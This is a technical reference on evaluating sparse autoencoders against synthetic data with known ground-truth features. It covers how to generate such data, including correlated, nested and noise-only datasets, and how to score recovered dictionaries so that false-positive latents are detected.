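# Testing sparse autoencoders on toy data with a known number of features, and detecting false positives from noise

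## Background: sparse autoencoders, features and false positives

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to split that activity into simpler parts. For each input, a layer of the larger network produces n numbers, called its activations, which define a point in n-dimensional space. The SAE reconstructs this point as a sum of a few directions from a long list it has learned. Researchers hope that each direction represents one property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. They call such a property, together with its direction, a feature.

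Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so an SAE's output can't be checked against one. With artificial data, it can. An experimenter picks some directions to serve as the ground-truth features, mixes them into data points, trains an SAE on the points alone, and checks whether it recovers the same directions. The experimenter can also make data with very few features, or none, and count the features the SAE finds that are not in the data.

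### Why a layer may hold more features than dimensions

A layer with n dimensions can hold at most n features if each feature's direction must be at right angles to all the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) described small networks that exceed this limit by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. When directions overlap, a readout along one also picks up some signal from the others. This interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from any one input.

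The smallest case has two features and one dimension. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), each feature f₁ and f₂ is either 0 or 1, and the single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores both. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, recovers f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). This readout fails only when both features are active, because h is then 0, the same value as when neither is active. If each feature is active independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², or once in 400 inputs when p is 0.05. A linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Three features can be stored similarly in a plane, as directions 120 degrees apart. Any feature that is active alone can be recovered exactly, but three equally active features cancel to zero, so no decoder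 can distinguish that case from one where no feature is active.

It is harder to establish whether language models store their features this way. In 2022 the *Toy Models* researchers knew of no unambiguous demonstration in a real network, and they thought it very unclear what would generalise from their small ones. People usually cite single neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but this can happen without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features' directions stay perpendicular. They also describe work on language models by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in which a sum of three neurons almost perfectly separated one compound word from other word combinations. Gurnee and colleagues took this as evidence of superposition, but did not try to show that the layer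 held more features than neurons. Superposition is therefore a reason to look for more than n directions, but it does not determine how many there are.

### How an SAE separates features

Older methods such as principal component analysis return at most n directions. An SAE has m hidden units, or latents, and m is usually much larger than n. It works in two steps. For an input x, the encoder computes the latent activations z, and the decoder turns them into a reconstruction x̂:

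z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

W is a matrix of encoder weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and the m columns together are the dictionary. The ReLU makes every activation zero or positive. A negative entry in b acts as a threshold, so its latent stays off until the input lies far enough along the latent's encoder direction.

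Training adjusts all these numbers to lower the average of the following loss over many inputs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the activations multiplied by λ, a coefficient the experimenter sets. Training also keeps each column of D at length one. Without that constraint, halving every activation and doubling every column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

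A two-dimensional example, calculated for this reference, shows the effect of the penalty. The input is x = (3, 4), which lies five units along the direction (0.6, 0.8), with λ = 1 and c = 0. If the dictionary has one latent along that direction, with encoder weights equal to the direction and a threshold of 0.5, its activation is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.5 = 4.5. The reconstruction is (2.7, 3.6), the squared error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, and the loss is 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. If the dictionary instead has latents along the two axes, with the same threshold, their activations are 2.5 and 3.5, the squared error is 0.5, and the loss is 0.5 + 6 = 6.5. With no threshold, both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, so reconstruction error alone does not distinguish them. The penalty makes their losses 5 and 7, which favours the single latent along the input's direction.

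The threshold of 0.5 comes from the loss. For a single latent whose correct activation is a, the sum (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2. An L1 penalty therefore makes activations too small, an effect known as shrinkage. If a is below λ/2, the loss is lowest when the latent is off, so a heavy penalty can erase a weak feature.

The same arithmetic applies however the point (3, 4) arose. The sparser dictionary is correct if the experimenter made the point from one feature along (0.6, 0.8), but wrong if the experimenter made it from two features along the axes that happened to be active together at strengths 3 and 4. Over a whole dataset, the outcome depends on how often the two features occur together in roughly that ratio. A diagonal latent seldom improves sparsity if they mostly occur alone, but improves it on almost every sample if they nearly always occur as such a pair. Shi and colleagues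 describe the same pressure in SAEs for language models, where using one latent for a combination of two properties requires fewer active latents than using one for each.

TopK, a newer design, drops the L1 penalty. It keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero, so the experimenter chooses the number of active latents directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (OpenAI, 2024) trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. In the example above, with k = 1 and no threshold, the axis dictionary keeps only the 4 and leaves a squared error of 9, while the diagonal latent leaves no error. So TopK removes the incentive to shrink activations, but it still favors one latent over two. Another drawback is that a TopK SAE will normally activate k latents even on pure noise, whereas an SAE with an L1 penalty can leave every latent off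 if the input is weak enough.

### What counts as recovering a feature, and what counts as an error

An SAE has recovered a ground-truth feature when one of its latents writes in nearly the same direction as the feature. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The experimenter has to set the threshold for how close to 1 counts as recovery. The order of the latents doesn't matter, since nothing in training ties latent 7 to feature 7.

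Good reconstruction cannot replace this comparison. An SAE with 2n latents, one pointing each way along each of the n axes, can reconstruct every input exactly without learning anything about the data, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x for any number x. Sparsity rules out this solution in most cases but does not guarantee the right one. Shi and colleagues therefore treat accurate recovery of feature values and identification of feature directions as separate claims that each need their own evidence.

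A dictionary can go wrong in three ways:

- A missed feature is a ground-truth feature that no latent matches.
- A duplicate is a surplus latent that matches a ground-truth feature which another latent already matches.
- A false positive is a live latent, one that does activate on the data, that matches no ground-truth feature.

Dead latents, which never activate, waste capacity but belong to none of these groups. One bad latent can produce several errors. For example, a latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. If the threshold is 0.9 and no other latent matches either feature, the experimenter records one false positive and two missed features.

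These errors differ in how much harm they do. A missed feature tends to leave part of the data unreconstructed, which a researcher may notice. Duplicates inflate the feature count, but each one still represents a real feature. With a false positive, a researcher may collect the inputs that activate the latent most, see that they resemble one another, and name the latent. The resemblance can be real, as it is for points near one corner of a square, without corresponding to a separate feature in the process that generated the data.

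### The question raised in 2022

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at the AI company Conjecture published *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They were slightly surprised to find that an SAE with an L1 penalty recovered nearly all the ground-truth features of a toy dataset. The results on a small language model looked so different that they could not tell whether they had found the model's features.

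The Conjecture researchers expected that if the dictionary had more latents than there were true features, the surplus latents would either die or repeat a feature that another latent had already found. They expected the penalty to kill most of the repeats. They did not consider a surplus latent that stays alive and matches no feature. Their toy data had 512 features and no added noise, so there was little in the data to produce such a latent, although they did list background noise as a possible reason the language model behaved differently.

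In the comments, a reader asked whether the losses for the language model were training or test losses. The reader expected activations to be noisy, and thought that an SAE could use many sparse features to overfit the noise unless there were vastly more samples than parameters. The reader also proposed running the method on data that clearly do not have many features, such as a mixture of a dozen Gaussians or points scattered at random over a unit square. If the method found many features in such data, it would be producing strong false positives. The reader suggested the first layer of the language model as a further baseline, because word embeddings should carry fewer features than later activations.

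One of the authors replied that the losses were training losses and agreed that noise might be a problem. The author strongly suspected that the language-model runs had too few data points, and was curious to see the results of the proposed tests. For the first layer, the author guessed that the number of features was close to the vocabulary size, about 50,000, and gave reasons why it could be higher or lower.

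The suspicion about data was reasonable. The largest dictionary in those runs had 102,400 latents, and the authors had stored about 15 million activation vectors. Even at 256 weights per latent, the decoder alone would have about 26 million weights, which is more than the number of samples (again a calculation made for this reference). The comparison is rough, because each vector supplies many numbers to fit, but the data fell far short of the vast surplus of samples that the reader had in mind. In a retrospective on the Conjecture report, one of its authors later gave a related diagnosis, strongly suspecting that the language-model SAEs were undertrained.

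### Two kinds of false positive

The reader's two suggestions, checking the test loss and trying data with few features, address different problems. A latent may fit chance patterns in the training samples. This is a sample-specific false positive, and it does not reduce the loss on new data.

In an extreme case, a TopK SAE with 1,000 latents and k = 1 can memorise 1,000 points of pure Gaussian noise in 256 dimensions. Each latent's decoder direction points at a different training point, and the encoder uses the same directions. Every training point then has its largest activation on its own latent, so the SAE reconstructs all 1,000 exactly. For a new noise point, the best of the 1,000 directions captures only about 4 per cent of the squared length, by a calculation made for this reference, and 1,000 random directions would do just as well. The memorisation can therefore be detected from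 the high test loss, even though the training loss is perfect.

A distribution-level false positive also matches no ground-truth feature, but it lowers the loss on new samples as well as on the training data. The diagonal latent from the earlier example is one if the two axis features usually occur together in the same ratio. New samples contain the same pairing, so the latent is as useful on them as it was in training. A low test loss therefore shows that an SAE has captured a regularity in the data, which may be a ground-truth feature or just another property of the distribution.

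More data would help against sample-specific false positives, since a latent that fits one accident among billions of samples barely reduces the training loss. It would not help against distribution-level false positives, because those latents reduce the average loss just as much however many samples there are. To detect them, a researcher needs data whose features are known, and must decide beforehand what counts as a feature. For twelve Gaussian clouds, the natural choice is the twelve centres, and a live latent that points at none of them is a false positive. For the unit square, it is less clear whether the right number of features is two, one for each coordinate, or zero.

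## Making test data whose number of features is known

Most toy datasets for SAEs come from one formula. With n dimensions and G ground-truth features, each data point is

x = s₁a₁v₁ + s₂a₂v₂ + … + s_G a_G v_G + ε

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one. The switch sᵢ is 1 if the feature is active on this sample and 0 otherwise, aᵢ is the feature's strength, and ε is noise. The experimenter picks the directions once, then draws new switches, strengths and noise for every sample.

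### The 2022 recipe

The Conjecture toy data had n = 256, G = 512, about five active features per sample and no noise. The procedure was as follows:

1. Draw 512 random directions. For each one, draw 256 numbers from a normal distribution and divide them by the length of the vector they form.
2. Draw one sample from a 512-dimensional Gaussian with a random covariance matrix. Use the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal to turn each coordinate into a number between 0 and 1.
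3. Multiply the i-th number by a factor that shrinks exponentially with i, so that later features are rarer.
4. Multiply all the results by one constant so that they average 5/512. These are the probabilities pᵢ.
5. For each sample, switch feature i on with probability pᵢ, draw its strength uniformly between 0 and 1, and add up the active features.

Two random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√256, or about 0.06. But the closest of the 511 other features to any given feature typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.20 (calculated for this reference). A reader asked why the team had not taken the directions from a trained toy network. One of the authors replied that such networks place their features about as far apart as possible, and that random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly as far apart without any training.

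Steps 2 to 4 make some features more frequent than others. The team also meant these steps to make features fire together, but they don't. Once the probabilities are fixed, each switch is drawn independently, so knowing that feature 1 is active doesn't help predict whether feature 2 is. A reader pointed out that the recipe correlates only the probabilities, and a member of the team confirmed it.

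### Features that fire together

To make features fire together, the experimenter has to correlate the switches themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of synthetic data for SAEs, do this with Gaussian thresholds. For each sample they draw G correlated standard normal numbers, and they switch feature i on if its number exceeds

τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Each feature is then active with probability pᵢ, whatever the correlations. For p = 0.05 the threshold is 1.645. If two such features have Gaussian numbers with a correlation of 0.5, the second is active on about 24 per cent of the samples where the first is, compared with 5 per cent if they were independent (calculated for this reference). Correlated firing makes recovery harder, because it rewards an SAE for using one latent for both features.

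A full correlation matrix for 16,384 features would have 268 million entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by building each Gaussian number from 25 shared factors plus independent noise. Their standard factor weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the typical correlation between two features is only about 0.05 (also calculated for this reference). A dataset can therefore include correlations but be only a weak test of how an autoencoder handles them.

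Some concepts imply others. For example, every golden retriever is a dog. To model this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set a child feature's strength to zero wherever its parent is absent. They can also make children of the same parent mutually exclusive, so that if several would fire at once, the generator keeps one at random. Both rules make child features fire less often, so their initial probabilities have to be higher to compensate.

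Suppose "dog" is active on 5 per cent of samples, and each of four mutually exclusive breeds should be active on 1 per cent. Dividing 1 per cent by 5 per cent gives each breed a 20 per cent probability when a dog is present. Exclusion then removes some of these activations, leaving each breed active on about 0.74 per cent of samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correct for this by multiplying each breed's probability by 1 plus the sum of the probabilities of its three siblings, which here is 1.6. This raises the probability to 32 per cent before exclusion, and each breed is then active on 0.98 per cent of samples after exclusion, close to the target. The example is a calculation made for this reference.

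### Frequencies, strengths and noise

Toy features can all be equally frequent, but in real data many features are probably rare. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) generated 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. In one version, every feature had a probability of 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·². The most frequent 23 per cent of features in that second version produce 90 per cent of all activations (calculated for this reference), so an SAE can reconstruct most of the data while missing most of the features. The rarest features appear about three times in a million samples. An SAE can't learn a feature that almost never occurs in its training data, so the experimenter should record how often each feature occurred there.

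The distribution of feature strengths also matters. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 includes many activations close to zero, which are hard to tell from interference. Korznikov and colleagues drew strengths from a log-normal distribution centred on 1, which has few values near zero. Both methods give every feature the same distribution of strengths. When a reader questioned this in the 2022 data, a co-author agreed that there was no principled reason for it and suggested making some features systematically weaker than others.

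The noise ε is usually independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of the n dimensions, which adds nσ² to the average squared length of a sample. In the 2022 data, the features contribute about 5 × 1/3 = 1.67 to the squared length. Noise with σ = 0.025 is only a twentieth of the average strength of an active feature, but over 256 dimensions it adds 0.16, which is the noise floor. An SAE that captured every feature and fitted no noise would reach an explained variance of about 0.91, and a higher value would mean it had fitted some of the noise (calculated for this reference).

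The Conjecture researchers proposed two further changes to the toy data after their language-model results failed to match the toy results. The first was to jitter the directions, so that a feature points a slightly different way on each sample and the natural target is its average direction. The second was to use directions with only positive entries, because the activations they had studied were mostly positive. Unless the experimenter subtracts the mean first, this makes the data much harder to separate, because two directions with random positive entries have a cosine of about 0.64 (calculated for this reference).

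### The objection to a ratio of 2

Several readers thought that 512 features in 256 dimensions was too easy. One wrote that two features per dimension seemed too few, and another called the ratio very favourable because features would not interfere strongly with one another. One author agreed, saying that he had not considered strong interference before, that it was clearly the right regime for real networks, and that it probably explained much of the mismatch between the toy data and the language model.

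Korznikov and colleagues repeated the objection in 2026. They wrote that earlier synthetic tests typically used about 2 features per dimension, which simplifies the problem, while SAEs in practice have 32 to 256 latents per dimension. Their own data have 32 features per dimension. However, researchers choose the size of a dictionary, so it is weak evidence of how many features a network has.

The ratio is also only part of what makes their data harder. A calculation made for this reference compares the two recipes by the stray signal along an absent feature's direction, which comes from active features that overlap with the absent one. The typical size of this signal is √(kq/n), where k is the number of active features and q is the average squared strength. G does not affect this typical size, and matters only because the largest stray signal is larger when more features are absent.

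In the 2022 data, the typical stray signal is 0.08 and the largest is about 0.24, half the average strength of an active feature. Raising the ratio from 2 to 32, with 5 features still active, would make each feature 16 times rarer but increase the largest stray signal only to about 0.30. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, the typical stray signal is about 0.5 and the largest exceeds 1.5, more than the average strength of an active feature. These signals are larger mostly because 20 features are active in 100 dimensions, instead of 5 in 256.

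Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reach a similar conclusion about overlap between directions. With random directions, the cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions, but grows only with the square root of the logarithm of G, the number of features. They put it at about 0.15 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and estimate that a billion features in about 2,000 dimensions would overlap about as much. (Their shortcut formula, √(ln G / n), gives 0.11 for the first case, so the exact distribution is safer.) By this measure, their data overlap less than the 2022 data, despite having 21 features per dimension. The 2022 data did have little interference, as the objection claimed, but a test should vary the ratio of features to dimensions and the number of active features separately.

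### When two sets of features fit the same data

A set of features is identifiable if no other set could have generated the same data. If the set is not identifiable, no method can tell from the data which set the experimenter used, so scoring an SAE against that set can count it as wrong for finding another set that could have generated the same data.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) describes three ambiguities. Two of them, order and scale, are harmless because scoring by cosine similarity ignores both. The third is more serious because the features in one set may be combinations of the features in another.

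The diagonal latent in the earlier example was such a combination. If two features v₁ and v₂ always occur together in the same ratio, one feature describes the data as well as the generator's two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions. If the strengths of v₁ and v₂ vary independently, the samples fill the wedge between them, and its edges give the two directions. This relies on the further assumption that strengths are never negative.

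Parent and child features can cause a related problem. If the child's strength is always a fixed multiple β of the parent's, every sample in which either is active lies along v_parent or along v_parent + βv_child. A dictionary with these two directions needs one active latent per sample, whereas the generator's own directions need two whenever the child is present. Sparsity therefore favours the first dictionary, which the experimenter would mark as wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's option of scaling a child's strength by its parent's comes close to this case if the child's own strength varies little. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports combined latents at every learning rate and penalty coefficient tried.

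Mathematicians have worked out several conditions that rule such alternatives out. One uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2k, a data point has at most one description with k or fewer active features. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Random directions in 256 dimensions have a spark of 257, well above the 10 that it must exceed for samples with five active features.

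This condition assumes that the dictionary is already known. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, points out that whether the data also determine the dictionary depends on how the switches and strengths arise. With noise, the directions must also overlap little. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that meet such requirements. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof by Cui and colleagues that SAEs recover extremely sparse features whose dot products are all zero or negative. At most 2n directions in n dimensions can have such dot products, so the proof does not cover data with more than two features per dimension.

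Chen and colleagues prove a result that allows more features and does not assume their number is known. It requires few active features per sample, reasonably strong activations and nearly perpendicular feature directions. Features must also rarely occur together, so that among the samples that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature is far below 1/√G. Any alternative set of features that meets the same conditions either closely matches the original set or splits some of the original features into several.

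In the 2022 data, the average feature has a probability of 0.01, which is below the 1/√G value of 0.044. In the unequal-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues, the most frequent features have a probability of about 0.06, which is above the 1/√G value of 0.018. Nested data break the condition completely, because a parent feature is present on every sample that contains its child. (These comparisons were calculated for this reference.) The features may still be recoverable, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But when Chen and colleagues tested their own training method, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√G. It is therefore less certain in more realistic toy datasets that the official features are the only correct answer.

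### Data with few sparse features, or none

In data made of **Gaussian clusters**, each sample is one of K centres μ₁ to μ_K, picked at random, plus Gaussian noise, so x = μₖ + ε. This is the original formula with exactly one feature active at constant strength, so the natural answer is K latents, one pointing at each centre.

If the decoder's constant term c equals one of the centres, an SAE needs only K − 1 latents, which point from that centre to the others. When the centres are perpendicular and equally far from the origin, each latent then has a cosine of only 0.71 with the centre it represents, and would fail a threshold of 0.9. The experimenter can avoid this by fixing c at the mean of the data and subtracting the same mean from the centres before comparing them with the latents.

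Explained variance can also mislead here. For example, if twelve clusters in 256 dimensions have perpendicular centres, each 16 units from the origin, and σ = 1, the clusters are far apart, but twelve perfect latents explain only about 48 per cent of the variance (calculated for this reference). The rest is noise within the clusters. A researcher who didn't know the true number of features might well respond by adding more latents. If the clusters are elongated, one could argue that their long axes are features too.

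**Points in a square or cube** have coordinates drawn independently and uniformly, for instance between −1 and 1. In terms of the original formula, the n axes are the features and every switch is always on. The number of features could then be n, 2n with one latent pointing each way along each axis, or zero if a feature has to be absent from most samples to count. None of these counts includes the corners (four in a square, 2ⁿ in an n-dimensional cube), so latents that point at corners are false positives.

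**Isotropic Gaussian noise.** The data is pure noise, x = ε, with each coordinate drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The sensible feature count is zero, because the distribution looks the same after any rotation and the n axes describe it no better than any other n perpendicular directions. A cube does change when rotated, so its axes are at least definite candidates for features.

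**Gaussian noise with a real covariance.** The first step is to compute the mean and covariance matrix C of a language model's activations, and to find a matrix L for which LLᵀ = C. Each sample is then the mean plus Lε, where ε is isotropic Gaussian noise of variance 1. The samples have the same variances and pairwise correlations as the real activations, but none of their other structure. Korznikov and colleagues sampled this way, using a covariance estimated on 100,000 tokens, but they used the samples as initial decoder directions, not as test data.

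The number of sparse features is again zero, but this answer is easier to dispute because the cloud is longer in some directions than in others. In the language model, the longest directions may reflect real features, and a latent along one of them has captured something true about the data. The dataset is most useful for comparison. If an SAE scores as well on the artificial noise as on the real activations, the score does not show that the activations contain sparse features.

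### A minimum set of datasets

No single dataset can test for every kind of error, so the set below includes one dataset of each main type. Each dataset needs a separate test sample from the same generator. Within a comparison, the number of dimensions, the total variance and the SAE's settings should stay the same, so that only the structure of the data changes.

| Dataset | Expected number of features | What it guards against |
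|---|---|---|
| Sparse sum, independent features, ratio of 2, no noise | G | Faulty code or poor training settings, which would make every later failure meaningless |
| Sparse sum with a high ratio, more active features, unequal frequencies and known noise | G, leaving out features too rare to learn | Conclusions that hold only for easy data |
| Sparse sum with correlated and parent-child features | G, if the strengths vary independently | Latents that merge features which occur together |
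| A dozen Gaussian clusters | 12 | Many reported features where there are few |
| Uniform points in a cube | n, 2n or 0, as decided beforehand | Latents that reflect the outline of the data |
| Isotropic Gaussian noise | 0 | Scores that look good without any structure to find |
| Gaussian noise with the covariance of real activations | 0 sparse features | Crediting sparse features with what the covariance alone can produce |

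## Scoring a dictionary so that surplus features count against it

After training an SAE on toy data, the experimenter compares two lists of directions, the G true features and the m latents. To compute the most common score, the experimenter looks for a latent that matches each true feature. Latents that match no feature don't affect this score.

### Mean max cosine similarity

The Conjecture researchers used this score in 2022 under the name mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For each true feature vᵢ, it takes the largest cosine with any latent direction dⱼ, and then averages over the features:

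MMCS = (1/G) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, dⱼ)

An MMCS of 1 means that every true feature has a latent pointing in exactly the same direction. MMCS leaves out every latent that is not the best match for any feature, so the number of latents can differ from the number of true features, which the Conjecture researchers found useful.

Suppose the data have 12 true features and the SAE has 512 live latents, of which 12 match the features perfectly and 500 match nothing. MMCS is 1, although 98 per cent of the latents are false positives. It would also be 1 if the 500 were duplicates or dead.

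The problem disappears when m equals G, because if every feature perfectly matches its own latent, no latents are left over. It returns whenever the dictionary has more latents than there are true features. The 2022 tests included dictionaries eight times too large, with 4,096 latents for 512 features. At least 3,584 of those latents were surplus, and MMCS could not show what kind they were.

MMCS also lets one latent count as the best match for several features. The earlier latent, halfway between two perpendicular features, has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Adding a second latent perpendicular to both features leaves MMCS at 0.71, even though the second latent matches neither.

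### One-to-one matching

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, allows each latent to match only one feature. *Position* and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso both use it. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total cosine, ignoring signs, and the score is

MCC = (total |cos| of the best pairing) / min(m, G)

In the two-feature example, MCC can match only one feature to the halfway latent and must match the other to the useless one. The score is therefore (0.71 + 0)/2, or about 0.35.

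Because MCC divides by the smaller of the two counts, unpaired latents again have no effect on the score. With 12 features and 512 latents, the best pairing contains 12 pairs, each with a cosine of 1. Dividing their sum by 12 gives an MCC of 1, regardless of what the other 500 latents represent. *Position* reports an MCC of 0.95 for 160 latents and 80 true features, but that figure describes only 80 of the latents.

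If the dictionary is too small, MCC leaves out the missed features instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) built a "perfect oracle" for data with 16,384 features. Its 4,096 latents copy the first 4,096 features exactly, so its MCC is 1, although it has no latent for the other 12,288. MMCS would reflect those missing features.

Dividing by the larger count would lower the score to 0.02 for the 12-in-512 dictionary and 0.25 for the oracle. But a researcher could not tell from a single low score whether the dictionary has too many latents or too few, so it is better to report the two errors separately.

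MCC uses the absolute value of the cosine, so a latent that points directly away from a feature gets full credit. But an SAE whose activations are never negative can't use that latent to reconstruct the feature when its strength is positive. If all feature strengths in the toy data are positive, the signed cosine is the right choice. *Position* drew strengths from a normal distribution, so its features can have negative strengths and the absolute value makes sense.

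### Scores that start from the latents

The simplest way to expose the surplus is to reverse MMCS. For each live latent, take its largest cosine with any true feature:

best cosine of latent j = maxᵢ cos(vᵢ, dⱼ)

In the 12-in-512 example, suppose the data have 256 dimensions and the 500 surplus latents point in random directions. Each surplus latent's highest cosine similarity with any of the 12 features is about 0.10, so the mean over all 512 latents is about 0.12 (calculated for this reference). A histogram is more informative because it shows 12 latents at 1 and 500 near 0.1.

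If the 500 latents were duplicates, however, their best cosines would all be 1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *uniqueness* score detects such duplicates. It finds the best-matching feature for every latent, counts how many different features appear, and divides by the number of latents. With 12 features and 512 latents, uniqueness is at most 12/512, or about 2 per cent.

Uniqueness doesn't measure how good each match is, so it is the same 2 per cent whether the surplus latents are duplicates or false positives. It can also be high for a useless dictionary. If 4,096 random latents are each matched to the nearest of 16,384 features, few share a match, and uniqueness is about 0.9 (calculated for this reference). The score should therefore be read alongside the best cosines.

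### Whether a latent fires on the right samples

All the scores so far compare directions, which come from the decoder. The encoder determines when each latent is active, and those activations can be wrong even if every direction is right. So Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. The latent fires when its activation is above zero, and the feature is present when its switch is 1.

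- Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present.
- Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only if both are high.

For example, suppose a feature is present in 1,000 of 100,000 samples, and its latent fires on 1,500 samples, including 900 that contain the feature. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.72. Accuracy is 99.3 per cent, but a latent that never fires would reach 99 per cent, so accuracy is of little use for rare features.

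Precision and recall should also be reported separately, because different faults lower them. Consider twelve equally common clusters, each with its own feature. A false positive that fires on a random 1 per cent of all samples has a precision of 0.08 and an F1 of 0.02. Another false positive might fire only within one cluster, on the 10 per cent of that cluster's samples whose noise points in a certain direction. It has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, so it would look like an excellent detector if only precision were reported.

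A correct dictionary can have low precision too. Suppose a TopK SAE has twelve latents, one for each cluster, but k is 4. If four latents fire on every sample, three of them are wrong each time. Recall is 1, but precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4. Comparing the SAE's average L0 with that of the true features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do, is a quick way to spot this. Here the two would be 4 and 1.

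One of Chanin's controls shows why both kinds of score are necessary. The control shuffles a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. This doesn't change MMCS, MCC or uniqueness, because they don't depend on the order of the latents. But each latent now fires for one feature and writes the direction of another, so F1 falls to roughly chance if it compares each latent with the feature nearest to its decoder direction.

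### Sorting the latents into groups

After removing the dead latents, an experimenter can use these measures to sort the rest into the groups defined earlier. If several latents pass the match threshold for the same feature, the one with the highest cosine is the match and the others are duplicates.

Which latents count as dead depends on how many samples the experimenter checks. A latent that fires on average once in a million samples has a 37 per cent chance of not firing in a million samples, and a 5 per cent chance of not firing in three million (calculated for this reference). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many latents their training code had treated as dead still fired occasionally. An experimenter who uses a small evaluation set would class such latents as dead and leave them out of the count of false positives.

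False positives also differ in how often they fire, so their share of activations is worth reporting alongside their share of latents. In the 12-in-512 example, if each sample contains exactly one true feature and each surplus latent fires on 1 per cent of samples, the 500 surplus latents produce five activations per sample on average and the 12 correct ones produce one. False positives then make up 98 per cent of the latents and 83 per cent of the activations.

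### The cosine that chance alone produces

Everything above relies on a threshold for counting a match. A large dictionary will contain a feature fairly close to any direction by chance, and the chance cosine measures how close.

Take a fixed feature and one random direction in n dimensions. The probability that their cosine exceeds some value t is at most exp(−nt²/2), a bound that Korznikov and colleagues use for a related purpose. Among m random directions, the expected number that exceed t is therefore at most m exp(−nt²/2). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for t gives

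chance cosine ≈ √(2 ln(m) / n)

The estimated average best match is 0.22 for 512 latents in 256 dimensions, the size of the 2022 test, and 0.40 for the 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues used. Both are slight overestimates. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution of the squared cosine between two random directions in n dimensions, which is a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 1)/2. With this distribution, the averages are about 0.19 and 0.35, or 0.20 and 0.36 if opposite directions count as matches (calculated for this reference).

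An MMCS of 0.35 would thus be clearly above chance in the first setting, but in the second it would mean that training had found nothing. The chance cosine also rises with m, so part of any gain in MMCS from a larger dictionary is due to chance.

The problem is much worse in few dimensions. *Position* includes a small test with 16 features in 8 dimensions, where the closest of 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of 0.68 with a given feature. One-to-one matching lowers the average to roughly 0.6 (both figures were estimated for this reference). *Position* reports an MCC of 0.63 for a standard SAE in this test, so that SAE scores about the same as an untrained dictionary would. Its TopK SAE scores far higher, at 0.97.

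In two dimensions, cosines are almost uninformative. Eight evenly spaced latents are 45 degrees apart, so every direction lies within 22.5 degrees of one of them. The cosine of 22.5 degrees is 0.92, so a threshold of 0.9 would count any feature as recovered, whatever the data. Eight random latents would match about 71 per cent of features at that threshold. Limiting these chance matches to 5 per cent of features would require a threshold of about 0.9998 (calculated for this reference). For points in a square, the latents' angles and their stability across training runs are better evidence than a count of matches.

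### Setting the threshold

The match threshold should be one that random dictionaries almost never pass. To find it, the experimenter can generate 1,000 dictionaries of random directions with the same m and n as the SAE and record each one's highest cosine with any true feature. The threshold is the value that only 1 per cent of these maximum cosines exceed.

The bound above gives a safe threshold without simulation. There are mG pairs of a latent and a feature, so the chance that any pair exceeds t is at most mG exp(−nt²/2). Keeping this bound below 1 per cent requires a threshold of 0.37 with 512 latents and 512 features in 256 dimensions, and 0.64 with 3,200 of each in 100 dimensions (calculated for this reference).

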